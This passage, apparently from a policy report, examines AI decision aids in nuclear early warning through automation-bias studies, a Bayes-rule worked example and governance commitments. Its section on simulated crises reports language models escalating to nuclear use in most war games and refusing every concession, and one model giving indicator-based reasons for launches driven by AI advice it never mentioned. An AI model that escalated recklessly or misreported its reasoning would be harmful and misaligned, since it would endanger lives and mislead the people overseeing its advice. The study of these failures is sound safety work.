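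### Knowing a little about AI

The 2023 study by Horowitz and Kahn is the largest on this subject in a military setting. They asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or enemy. After each answer, most participants received a suggestion, randomly right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answers.

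People who knew the least about AI changed their answers 20 per cent of the time after AI advice. The figure was 25 per cent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this to mean that novices distrust AI, people with some exposure trust it too much, and people who know it well trust it about the right amount.

The curve is plausible, but the evidence for its far end is thin because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both questions on AI knowledge correctly. Changing an answer also doesn't necessarily show bias, since some of the advice was right. The more practical result may be that people who were better at the task on their own switched less often after AI advice. Those who got every practice picture right switched 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right.

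### What soldiers and cadets do

Experiments with military people are recent, and most have found less automation bias than the older research would suggest.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same aircraft test on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, and civilians did so in 9.0 per cent. In trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjustment for differences between the groups.

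The cadets followed bad advice about half as often as the civilians. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may be the reason, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at recognising aircraft. They identified 77 per cent of the practice pictures correctly, while the civilians identified 52 per cent, barely better than chance, and so had more reason to rely on advice. The adjusted comparison allows for practice scores, but five practice pictures are a crude measure of skill.

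The study's other main finding is that cadets and civilians alike rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this figure is probably much too high. If it were right, distrust would be a far bigger problem than over-trust. The study counted people as following advice only if they switched their answer to match it. Its 516 cadet trials match almost exactly the number expected if it included every easy round with AI advice (236 cadets, five easy rounds each, four ninths of them with an AI). The 45 per cent therefore seems to include cadets who had already answered correctly and had no reason to switch when the AI agreed. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge a milder version of this problem, that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

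One encouraging result doesn't depend on that figure. Cadets rightly considered how well the adviser had been tested, switching nearly twice as often when it was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference.

Dobos and colleagues found even less deference among 81 Australian officer cadets. Each cadet watched twelve short films of a stranger approaching friendly troops and either used a mouse to shoot or held fire. Some films had labels like those image-recognition software adds, such as a box around an object with its name, and some of those labels were wrong. Neither the correct nor the incorrect labels made a detectable difference to the cadets' decisions. Dobos and colleagues think the cadets trusted their own eyes enough to ignore the labels.

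A watch officer, however, sees a missile only through sensors and software. The Australian result therefore applies best where the aid comments on something the officer can judge independently, such as a satellite image or a radar track, and much less where it gives a score that combines several sources.

The largest military experiment is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. They rebuilt the interface of a real AI targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the AI, especially if many civilians might die. The difference disappeared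 when participants received more detailed information about each target. The experiment found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is one study with clear limitations.

This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically prefer machines, but weaker evidence that they would catch a machine's mistakes, because someone can trust an AI less than a colleague and still trust it too much. Closing the gap between AI and human advice also doesn't necessarily improve anyone's judgment, since extra detail could make people more willing to accept bad recommendations as well as good ones.

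Reports from actual wars also look less reassuring. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, cites reporting that Israeli personnel in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that identified suspected Hamas members and was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. Kahn and colleagues think early accounts of operators having only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the way Lavender was used reflected the error rates commanders had accepted. If so, the fault lay more with the rules than with the operators' psychology, which would be consistent with the experiment.

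Keating also describes a case much closer to early warning. In September 2026, CNN reported that US forces had prepared to board a Chinese ship because an analyst, using AI, had wrongly reported that it carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered the mistake. The public account leaves out how the analyst used the AI and who caught the error, so it's hard to tell how much of this was automation bias. But the people who sent the aircraft were presumably working from the analyst's report, and had less chance than the analyst to see what was wrong with it.

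### An experiment in Petrov's position

None of those experiments involved nuclear weapons. An undergraduate thesis came closer by putting 113 people in a position something like Stanislav Petrov's, in which an AI warned of an attack but other evidence suggested there wasn't one.

Participants worked through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. They saw 25 early-warning indicators for each crisis, ranging from "no abnormalities" to a sudden near-silence in North Korean communications. They had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that the experimenter had written but that was presented as the work of an AI trained on military data.

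The first four crises were practice, and participants learned after each one whether North Korea had launched. One group's AI gave sensible assessments all four times. The other group's AI failed once, giving an absurdly high risk for a quiet situation. In the fifth crisis the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the AI put the chance of a launch at 67 per cent and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

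| Group | People | Struck first in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 34 | 3 (8.8%) |
| AI that had been reliable | 35 | 11 (31.4%) |
| AI that had failed once | 44 | 4 (9.1%) |

(The thesis's summary reports percentages. These group sizes are the only ones that fit both the percentages and the total of 113.)

Reliable AI advice more than tripled the rate of launches. After four correct predictions from the AI, nearly a third of the group chose to launch nuclear weapons against the evidence in front of them. A single earlier failure by the AI brought the rate back down to that of people with no AI. Participants' estimates of the danger followed the same pattern.

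The result is also fragile. It rests on the difference between eleven people in one group and three in another, and if two of the eleven had held fire, that difference would not have passed the usual test of statistical significance. About two thirds of the participants had no relevant expertise, and only 9 per cent had any connection to the military. Four practice rounds can't reproduce months of working with a system. No group received the same advice from a human, so some of the effect may be ordinary deference to any adviser that had been right four times in a row.

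The participants' task also differed from Petrov's. He had to judge whether an alarm was real, while they had to decide whether to fire first, which is a president's decision. The result therefore applies more to the top of the warning chain than to the watch officer.

The thesis ran the same test on two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each condition. Without AI advice, neither model launched in the fifth crisis. With advice from the reliable AI, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 cited the indicators as its reasons and did not mention the advice. Both models are now badly out of date, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, a designer shouldn't count a second model as an independent check if it has read the first one's conclusion.

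The most hopeful result in the experiment came from the group that saw the AI fail, and it has made staged failures a popular idea for training. But the fifth crisis was another false alarm of the same sort as the one this group had just seen. Nobody tested what they would have done if the AI had been right and the indicators misleading, so they may have learned to judge the AI's advice carefully or simply to ignore it.

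### When false alarms teach people to ignore true ones

People tend to ignore a machine after enough false alarms. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, gave people a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, some of them false. About nine in ten participants matched how often they responded to how often the alarms were true. If a quarter of the alarms were true, they responded to roughly a quarter of all alarms.

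Responding to alarms only as often as past alarms have proved true is a bad strategy when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, because people will ignore some true alarms. It would be disastrous in missile warning, where every alarm of a large nuclear attack so far has been false, so a crew following this strategy would never respond.

Crews do respond to alarms because their procedures require it, as Strategic Air Command's crews did on 6 June 1980, but procedures can't make them expect an alarm to be real. A crew that has sat through thousands of conferences in which there was no attack may look for an innocent explanation first, and it will nearly always find one.

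There is good evidence that frequent false alerts do not always lead people to ignore true ones. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 warnings, issued during actual air traffic control operations, that two aircraft were getting too close. About 45 per cent were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no sign that they ignored true alerts or reacted more slowly. Controllers had often started to fix the problem before the alert came.

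The difference probably comes from what people could see. Controllers had the aircraft on their own screens and could tell false alerts from true ones, so false alerts did little harm and didn't lead them to ignore real ones. People who have only the alarm can't tell the difference, so they can only adjust how often they believe it. Being able to see the evidence would also explain why the Australian cadets ignored bad labels. Seeing the evidence helps people who have the time and skill to use it. Skitka's students are an exception, since they had accurate gauges and still followed the aid, but they were also busy with another task, whereas checking for conflicts is a large part of a controller's job.

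Distrusting a machine that is right can also kill people. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues say that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew rejected the identification. That slightly overstates what Aegis did, because it did not settle the question for the crew. The US Navy's investigation found that the system's data showed the aircraft climbing, while members of the crew reported it descending towards them. They were in a gun battle with Iranian boats and expected an attack. On either account, Aegis displayed information that could have saved the airliner, but the frightened crew did not use it.

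### What to expect from trained crews

No experiment has tested a real warning crew using an AI aid under real stress, so any prediction involves some guesswork. Surveys don't fill this gap. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges what affects their trust in AI for strategic decisions, but their answers may not match what they would do with three minutes left to decide.

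The military experiments deserve more weight than the student ones. They suggest that on an ordinary day, a trained watch officer with the sensor data on screen will be fairly hard to mislead, because that officer knows the job and has seen many false alarms. Over-trust looks more likely higher in the chain of command. A commander who joins the call late, hears a score and a summary, and has no time to look at anything else can only accept or reject the advice. Participants in the Petrov-style experiment at least had 25 indicators to read, and nearly a third of those with the reliable AI still struck first.

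Stress could make people rely on the aid more or less. High stakes may make people put in more effort, and the Israeli participants were most sceptical of the AI when the most civilians were at risk. But a high-stakes experiment lacks the interruptions of a real crisis. Heavy workload and time pressure generally make automation bias worse, and a real crew would have years of good experience with the aid, compared with only four rounds in the thesis.

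A crisis also changes what people expect to see. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a nuclear-crisis simulation in which participants embraced AI advice when it reinforced their views and dismissed it when it contradicted them. Outcomes often depended more on who spoke confidently than on the data. The simulation was a workshop with a prototype and lacked the controls of an experiment, but its results match what happened on the Vincennes and in Israel in 1973.

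If warning crews behave the same way, when they trust the aid matters more than how much they trust it on average. Officers would be most likely to believe a false alarm in a tense week, when they already fear an attack, and most likely to explain away a true alarm in a calm week. Their trust in the aid could therefore be right on average but too high in the tense week and too low in the calm one.

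## Deciding what the decision aid may do

Designers should decide what the aid may do before they decide how it should present data. Careful wording can help a watch officer weigh a doubtful radar track, but it can't do much for a president who has six minutes to decide and is looking at a screen that recommends a launch.

Most proposed uses of a decision aid fall under six tasks. The table lists them from least to most influential and assumes the three minutes that crews have for a preliminary assessment. The last column is a judgement because the answer depends on the crew and the display.

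| Task | Worst wrong output | Can a person check it in three minutes? |
|---|---|---|
| Flag a faulty sensor | Discredits a working sensor during a real attack | Usually, by calling the site or comparing feeds |
| Filter false tracks | Hides a real missile | Yes, if the track stays on the screen |
| Fuse sensors | Spreads one sensor's error across the whole picture | Partly, if the separate feeds stay on the screen |
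| Estimate the probability of attack | Sends a confident wrong number up the chain | The evidence, yes, but not the number |
| Infer intent | Makes a test launch look like an attack, or an attack look like an exercise | No |
| Recommend a response | Leads to a launch against an attack that isn't happening | No |

### From checking sensors to advising presidents

Software that detects odd sensor behaviour could have helped in June 1980, when a faulty chip made the missile counts fluctuate. It can run all day, so it will find most faults when there is no alarm and the crew has time to telephone the site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarises a roundtable of more than 60 specialists, lists maintenance and anomaly detection among the uses to try first. The danger is that, during a real attack, the aid could wrongly mark a radar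 as unreliable just as the radar starts tracking warheads. The crew would then lose its second sensor and have a reason to wait.

A false track is an object that the system follows as if it were a missile, such as the old rocket body of October 1979. *Machine Learning and Nuclear Command* (Rautenbach, 2022) cites research suggesting that machine learning could help radars tell objects apart and so reduce false alarms. The simplest safeguard is to let the aid label a track as probable debris but never delete it. An officer can then see the track and overrule the label in seconds, whereas a deletion might go unnoticed and so never be overruled.

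Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT and former Joint Staff official, argues for sensor fusion in an essay in the Federation's report. AI could speed up the assessment by comparing new infrared and radar readings with past launches. Long thinks the risk of an AI false alarm is probably modest compared with the risk in the existing system. That is plausible for satellites and radars, provided the display still shows each feed separately.

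But Long also suggests adding intelligence on the other side's nuclear readiness and patrol patterns. The software would then be inferring intent, although this would still be called sensor fusion. Forces are more likely to be on alert in a tense week, so the fused score would rise when crews are most inclined to believe a false alarm.

A model that estimates the probability of attack would have to rely partly on synthetic (artificial) data, because there is no real attack to learn from. One of the 32 experts interviewed for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams et al., 2025) urged great care with such data. A model trained on invented attacks learns what its designers think an attack looks like. If they imagined hundreds of missiles, the model would probably rate five missiles as unlikely to be an attack, for much the same reason that Petrov doubted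 his alarm.

A popular remedy is to combine the answers of several models, which Shaw and colleagues call a "multi-model rule". This helps if the models make different mistakes, but in 1983 several models might all have mistaken the same sunlit clouds for missile launches.

Using computers to infer an adversary's intent is an old idea. Rautenbach recounts how the Soviet Union, fearing an American first strike in the early 1980s, assigned about 300 operatives to watch 292 indicators, ranging from the location of nuclear warheads to whether the National Archives had taken America's founding documents off display. The Soviets then used a primitive computer to try to calculate whether they should attack first. Modern AI could process far more intelligence, and some of the experts Shaw and colleagues interviewed hope it will reveal an adversary's intentions.

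Participants in Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) workshops doubted that any state would launch a pre-emptive attack based only on an algorithm's forecast. They expected leaders to wait for early-warning sensors to confirm it. Rautenbach is less sure, and makes the strong point that waiting for the sensors would defeat the purpose of having a forecast. A forecast of intent may still be useful to analysts who have days to debate it, but an officer with three minutes has time only to accept or reject it.

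Long shows how a reference tool could turn into one that recommends responses. American presidents already have the Black Book, a binder of reference material on nuclear options. The same pages could be put on a tablet, then linked to databases. The software could then predict what the president wants to know, and finally recommend options with pros and cons. Long thinks each step may be reasonable but probably adds risk. The Federation's answer to this drift is to require new testing, review and authorisation before a support tool takes on a more sensitive job.

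### How much AI people want

The most cautious proposal is a moratorium on opaque models, whose reasoning nobody can trace, in nuclear decision support. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, doesn't call for a general moratorium but makes much of the case for one. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) calls language models too "brittle, skewed, and opaque" for tasks like intelligence analysis for nuclear decisions. He wants detailed studies of how AI affects the whole system, and accepts that they may justify outright prohibitions in some areas. Models have become less brittle since then, but an officer still can't trace a model's reasoning in three minutes.

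Shanahan also gives the best argument against a moratorium. He thinks AI is almost certain to spread through the conventional sensors, intelligence systems and networks around the nuclear system, where it could influence nuclear decisions without leaders knowing. A ban on AI inside the warning centre would not stop an AI-written intelligence summary from reaching the commander by another route. Rautenbach lists keeping AI out of nuclear command altogether among his "unsatisfactory solutions", and notes that the people doing this work get tired and make biased judgements.

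A second group would let AI check sensors and help rule out false alarms, but not much more. The Federation's policy options come close to this. They favour "bounded monitoring" and sorting images over anything nearer to a decision, though the Federation offers them for discussion and does not claim that the participants agreed. Higgins (2025) goes somewhat further in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, written for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and accepts AI analysis of warnings if leaders can always check it against independent sources and the warning system still works with the AI switched off.

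An aid limited to identifying false alarms would still have to estimate the probability of attack, because calling an alarm false means judging that no attack is under way. It would also be biased towards missing real attacks, because it could only present evidence against one. It would be better to limit the aid to checkable facts, such as that the radar is working and should have detected something by now, and to let those facts count for or against an attack.

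Supporters of wider AI use argue that human analysts can't keep up with the data. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear and AI policy in the Biden administration, said in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that it is "profoundly wrong" to demand that AI be kept out of nuclear command entirely, because AI will greatly improve warning and detection. He would reserve the initial decision to use nuclear weapons for the president. Pranay Vaddi, a former National Security Council official, added that faster analysis might save a few minutes, which would matter a lot.

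US Strategic Command broadly shares this view. General Anthony Cotton, who led it at the time, told senators in March 2025 that the command "will use AI/ML to enable and accelerate decision-making", while keeping AI subordinate to human authority. Shanahan rightly quotes this as a good example of a commitment to human control, but the word "accelerate" is worrying. Time saved on analysis helps only if the commander can use it to think. A panellist at the Federation's roundtable argued that delay can calm a crisis, because diplomacy takes time, and Higgins says that AI should create time for decisions without rushing them.

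The amount of data is a good reason to let AI sort and track objects, but a poor reason to let it infer intent or recommend a response. Analysts can't look at every satellite image or follow hundreds of missiles by eye. But the facts that exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 were few, and people noticed them within minutes.

The aid should probably do only part of the work of estimating the probability of attack. It could report how well the sensor readings fit an attack and how well they fit a fault or a test launch. People would judge separately how likely the other side was to attack that week. Analysts could still use AI to study intent over days or weeks, as long as their conclusions stayed out of the aid's score.

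### Language models in simulated crises

The case against AI recommendations rests partly on how language models behave in simulated nuclear crises. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), an early study, tested models that are now long out of date by having them run invented countries. Most of the models escalated, some entered arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

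Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more elaborate test on newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move and announced an intention. It then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

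Claude used at least tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Both sides made nuclear threats or displays, as distinct from nuclear use, in 95 per cent of games. All-out war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times only because the game's random accidents made its choices more extreme. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when losing.

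Time pressure seemed to make GPT-5.2 far more likely to use nuclear weapons, which it did in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. These percentages are consistent with one game in six and eight in eight, if the game against its own copy counts twice. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. The result is still a concern for anyone planning to use such a model during a missile warning, which always comes with a deadline.

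The games also tested how well models infer intent. The models predicted one another fairly accurately until an opponent changed its behaviour under a deadline. In two games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint just before GPT-5.2 destroyed Gemini. In one of those games, Gemini noted that repeated empty threats might hide a real strike, but still predicted a milder move. Israeli analysts made a similar mistake in 1973.

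Advising a commander who badly wants to avoid a mistaken launch is a different task from playing to win a game. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing advice. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them crises. Eight models each answered every version of every scenario five times, picking a recommendation from a fixed list.

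As advisers, the models looked much more restrained. Each recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its crisis answers, though nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent. Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so the contrast can't be entirely due to different models. Part of the contrast arises because a model has many chances to use a weapon in a long game but only one when answering a single question. Payne's models also faced a rival and could lose.

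More worryingly, the models kept changing their advice. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. On 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something non-nuclear in others. In June 1980, officers realised something was wrong partly because the numbers kept changing, but a commander who reads one fluent recommendation gets no such clue. Consistency doesn't prove good judgement either, since Gemini gave the most consistent crisis answers and also recommended nuclear use most often.

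The models' recommendations also depended on details of the prompt. Models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. Another effect is harder to justify. Adding sentences which said that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised the rate by about eight percentage points for DeepSeek and four for GPT-5.2 and GLM, though the other five models showed no significant change. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

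The models in the benchmark could not ask for more information, although waiting for the second sensor is often the best response to an ambiguous alarm. Neither the benchmark nor Payne's games tested whether a model could tell a real alarm from a false one. The results therefore show that a language model's recommendation may depend on the wording of the prompt and on which run the commander sees, but not that a model would have misread the alarms of 1979 or 1983. This variability is reason enough to keep recommendations out of a warning aid, especially since some people in the Petrov-style experiment followed a bad one. Chernavskikh and Palayer (2025), in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, also warn that opaque recommendations can bias a decision-maker towards acting.

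### What governments require

Governments have made several promises about AI and nuclear weapons, mostly about who decides to launch. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement isn't binding. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* dismisses it as "low-hanging fruit", because national leaders were unlikely to hand that decision to a machine. The statement also doesn't mention the information a leader would use to decide.

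The US Congress took a similar approach in Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025. According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, the section makes it US policy that AI must not weaken the rule that people have to take "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That rule applies to carrying out a decision, and a warning comes before the decision is made. An amendment from Senator Ed Markey, printed in the Congressional Record (2024) that July, went further and covered actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions. Encode, a campaign group that helped develop Section 1638, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the section allows AI in early warning. The Arms Control Association's factsheet, last reviewed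 in July 2026, lists no later act of Congress on the subject.

The executive branch has pledged to keep a human in the loop both in informing the president's decisions and in executing them. The Biden administration first made the pledge in 2022, and Britain and France joined a similar one that year. Strategic Command repeated the American pledge to Congress in 2025, and the Trump administration repeated it in May 2026. McGuire recalls that defence officials found the idea odd when he suggested it in 2021, and that it got into the policy almost because they had bigger things to worry about.

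It is unclear what the pledge requires of a warning display. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human in the loop covers weapons that need an operator to select and authorise targets, and is hard to apply to information. An officer who glances at a score of 90 per cent and passes it on is arguably in the loop. Su, Wan and colleagues note in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) that states have yet to define which actions must stay under human oversight. Russia has opposed using terms such as "traceability" and "explainability" in international agreements, arguing that international law doesn't define them. A rule on presenting warnings would need those terms.

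Two newer documents don't obviously fill the gap. The UN General Assembly passed a resolution in late 2025 on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, but such resolutions are recommendations, so no country has to change its displays. The Federation of American Scientists describes the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy as mainly about adopting AI faster, and contrasts that emphasis on speed with the panellist's argument for delay.

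None of the public commitments described here sets a standard for how an AI aid should present a warning, though classified instructions may say more. The Arms Control Association finds no agreed guidelines on how countries may use AI tools in nuclear operations. For now, the command that buys the aid has to set the limits. Its contract should list the permitted tasks and require new testing and approval before the aid takes on another. The vendor should also leave the recommendation feature out of the software rather than disable it, because someone could switch a disabled feature back on in a crisis.

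## Working out how likely an attack is after an alarm

People can easily misread the numbers from an aid that only reports how well sensor readings fit an attack. For example, a label of "95 per cent confidence" on an alarm often means that the detector raises an alarm in 95 of every 100 attacks. A commander needs to know how many of every 100 alarms are attacks. That number is usually much smaller, because quiet hours vastly outnumber attacks and give the detector far more chances to raise a false alarm.

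### The worked alarm

The numbers in this worked example are invented. A satellite reports five launches from an enemy's missile fields. Before the alarm, the chance of an attack in that hour, called the base rate, was 1 in 100,000. The satellite raises an alarm in 95 per cent of attacks and in 1 of every 1,000 hours without an attack.

Ten million hours like that one would include about 100 with an attack, and the satellite would raise an alarm in 95 of those. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms in the nearly ten million hours without an attack. Of roughly 10,095 alarms, 95 would be real, so the chance of an attack after an alarm is about 0.9 per cent.

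The alarm is still very informative, because it raises the probability of an attack more than 900-fold. A chance of nearly 1 in 100 that missiles are on the way is a very good reason to wake people up and check the radars, but it comes nowhere near justifying a launch.

The base rate and the false-alarm rate must cover the same length of time. A 1 in 100,000 chance of attack each hour adds up to about 8 per cent a year, which is probably too high for a calm period. An analyst who combined that yearly figure with the hourly false-alarm rate would wrongly conclude that the alarm was 99 per cent likely to be real.

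### Bayes' rule

The general method is Bayes' rule. Write A for an attack, Q for a quiet hour and S for the signal, and read P(A|S) as "the probability of an attack, given the signal". The rule gives one equation for each possibility:

P(A|S) = P(S|A) × P(A) / P(S)

P(Q|S) = P(S|Q) × P(Q) / P(S)

Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(S), the overall chance of getting the signal:

P(A|S) / P(Q|S) = [P(A) / P(Q)] × [P(S|A) / P(S|Q)]

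The odds of an attack after the signal equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the signal is if an attack is under way than if it is not. For the satellite, this ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.001, or 950. The odds before the alarm were 1 to 99,999, so the odds after it are 950 to 99,999, or about 1 to 105, which is the same 0.9 per cent.

This form of the rule lets the aid report the likelihood ratio of 950 and leave people to estimate the base rate. Engineers who test satellites can estimate the ratio, but the base rate depends on politics and intelligence.

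The likelihood ratio depends on both error rates. A detector that sounded constantly would catch every attack, but its likelihood ratio would be 1, so its alarms would not change the estimated probability of an attack. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) similarly says that anyone updating a probability must account for both false alarms and missed warnings.

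A machine-learning detector's score can also mislead, because it reflects the mix of launches and non-launches in the training data. Designers often use about as many of each, because a model trained on very few launches learns little about them. If the vendor discloses the mix, a designer can recover the likelihood ratio by dividing the odds implied by the score by the odds of a launch in the training data. With an even mix, a score of 95 per cent implies odds of 19 to 1, so the likelihood ratio is only 19. Even if every launch were an attack, applying that ratio to the worked alarm's base rate would give about a 1 in 5,000 chance of an attack.

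The figure of 950 is also an average over all the satellite's alarms. A very bright signal should count as stronger evidence of an attack than one that barely triggered the alarm. A report of five launches might be stronger or weaker evidence than a report of five hundred, depending on how the enemy would attack. Petrov relied on an assumption about this in 1983. An aid that adjusts its score for the size of the reported attack should display the assumption it used.

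### When a radar agrees, and when it doesn't

Suppose a radar also reports missiles. It does so in 95 per cent of the attacks that the satellite detects, and in 1 per cent of the satellite's false alarms. The radar report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 95, and it raises the chance of an attack from 0.9 per cent to about 47 per cent.

This calculation assumes that the two sensors err independently. If a shared fault makes the radar agree with half of the satellite's false alarms, the radar's likelihood ratio drops to 1.9 and the chance of an attack rises only to about 1.8 per cent. The watch officer would see the same two reports whether or not the sensors shared a fault. A fault in the software that merges the feeds could easily cause this. An aid that displays "confirmed by radar" should therefore also show whether the two feeds share any equipment or processing.

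A radar that detects nothing also provides evidence if it should have detected the missiles by now. The lack of a detection then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.05, which cuts the chance of an attack from 0.9 per cent to about 0.05 per cent. If it is too early to expect a detection, or the radar is out of order, the ratio is 1 and the estimate should stay the same.

The next table repeats the calculation for different base rates.

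| Chance of attack in that hour | Satellite alarm alone | Radar agrees, independent | Radar agrees, shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.09% | 8% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% | 47% | 1.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 90% | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 49% | 99% | 64% |

Designers should show users a table like this well before any alarm. During an alarm, the display could show just two or three results, one for each plausible base rate. If it showed only 47 per cent, users would not see that the figure depends on two assumptions, neither of which came from a sensor, and that different assumptions could have made it 8 or 1.8 per cent.

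### Who supplies the base rate

The table's bottom row could describe a severe crisis. A chance of 1 in 1,000 every hour adds up to about 27 per cent over thirteen days, the length usually given for the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, reports that President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, put it at 1 per cent.

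If the alarm in the worked example had sounded, Bundy and Kennedy could have agreed completely on how reliable the satellite was and still disagreed about whether the country was under attack. If their estimates are spread evenly over thirteen days, Bundy's implies about a 3 per cent chance of an attack after the alarm, and Kennedy's implies 55 to 68 per cent. These figures are only a rough illustration, because both men were estimating the chance of nuclear war in general.

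The display should name who supplied the base rate and when. An intelligence staff should probably set it before any alarm and revise it on a schedule. If someone sets it after an alarm has started, the alarm may influence their estimate, and the calculation would then count the alarm twice.

Political tension is also easy to count twice. Suppose a crisis justifies raising the base rate tenfold, to 1 in 10,000. After the satellite alarm, the probability of an attack is then about 9 per cent. If the aid's model has also used intelligence about the crisis to raise its score tenfold, the calculated probability rises to 49 per cent without any new evidence.

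NORAD once combined tension and sensor data in a way that hid which was which. *Appendix and Supplement* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Bruce Blair's account that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence. Positive indications from any two justified a "high-confidence" assessment, so a tense week plus one false satellite alarm could have been enough.

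This rule looks fairly reasonable in the worked alarm because the chance of an attack is similar in both cases: 47 per cent with two independent sensors in a calm period, and 49 per cent with one sensor in a severe crisis. But the cases call for different responses. In the crisis, the radars have yet to report, and their data could raise the chance to 99 per cent or lower it to about 5. A commander who hears only "high confidence" doesn't know that waiting a few minutes could settle whether an attack is under way.

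The same supplement also cites Blair as saying that, in a crisis, NORAD would have treated the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it. This is sensible only if sensors fail much more often during attacks than at other times. Sensors also fail for ordinary reasons, so an aid should have a measured rate of ordinary failures before it counts a failure as evidence of attack.

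No country has suffered a nuclear missile attack, so history offers no obvious base rate. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that the Cold War record of zero came from successful efforts to calm crises and doesn't show that the risk was low. Engineers who face this problem with reactors and spacecraft use probabilistic risk assessment, which Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, describes as studying the sequences of events that could lead to a catastrophe. This method helps when some of the earlier steps have happened often enough to estimate how likely they are, but someone still has to guess the chance that a leader will take the last step and decide to attack.

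### Where to set the alarm

A detector sounds an alarm when its reading passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases the chance of missing a real attack. Hart and Goldwater called finding the balance "a continuing problem" in 1980. The next table adds two invented threshold settings for the satellite in the worked example, with the base rate still at 1 in 100,000.

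| Threshold | Attacks caught | Quiet hours with a false alarm | False alarms a year | Chance of attack after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 1 in 100 | 88 | 0.1% |
| Worked alarm | 95% | 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| High | 80% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 7% |

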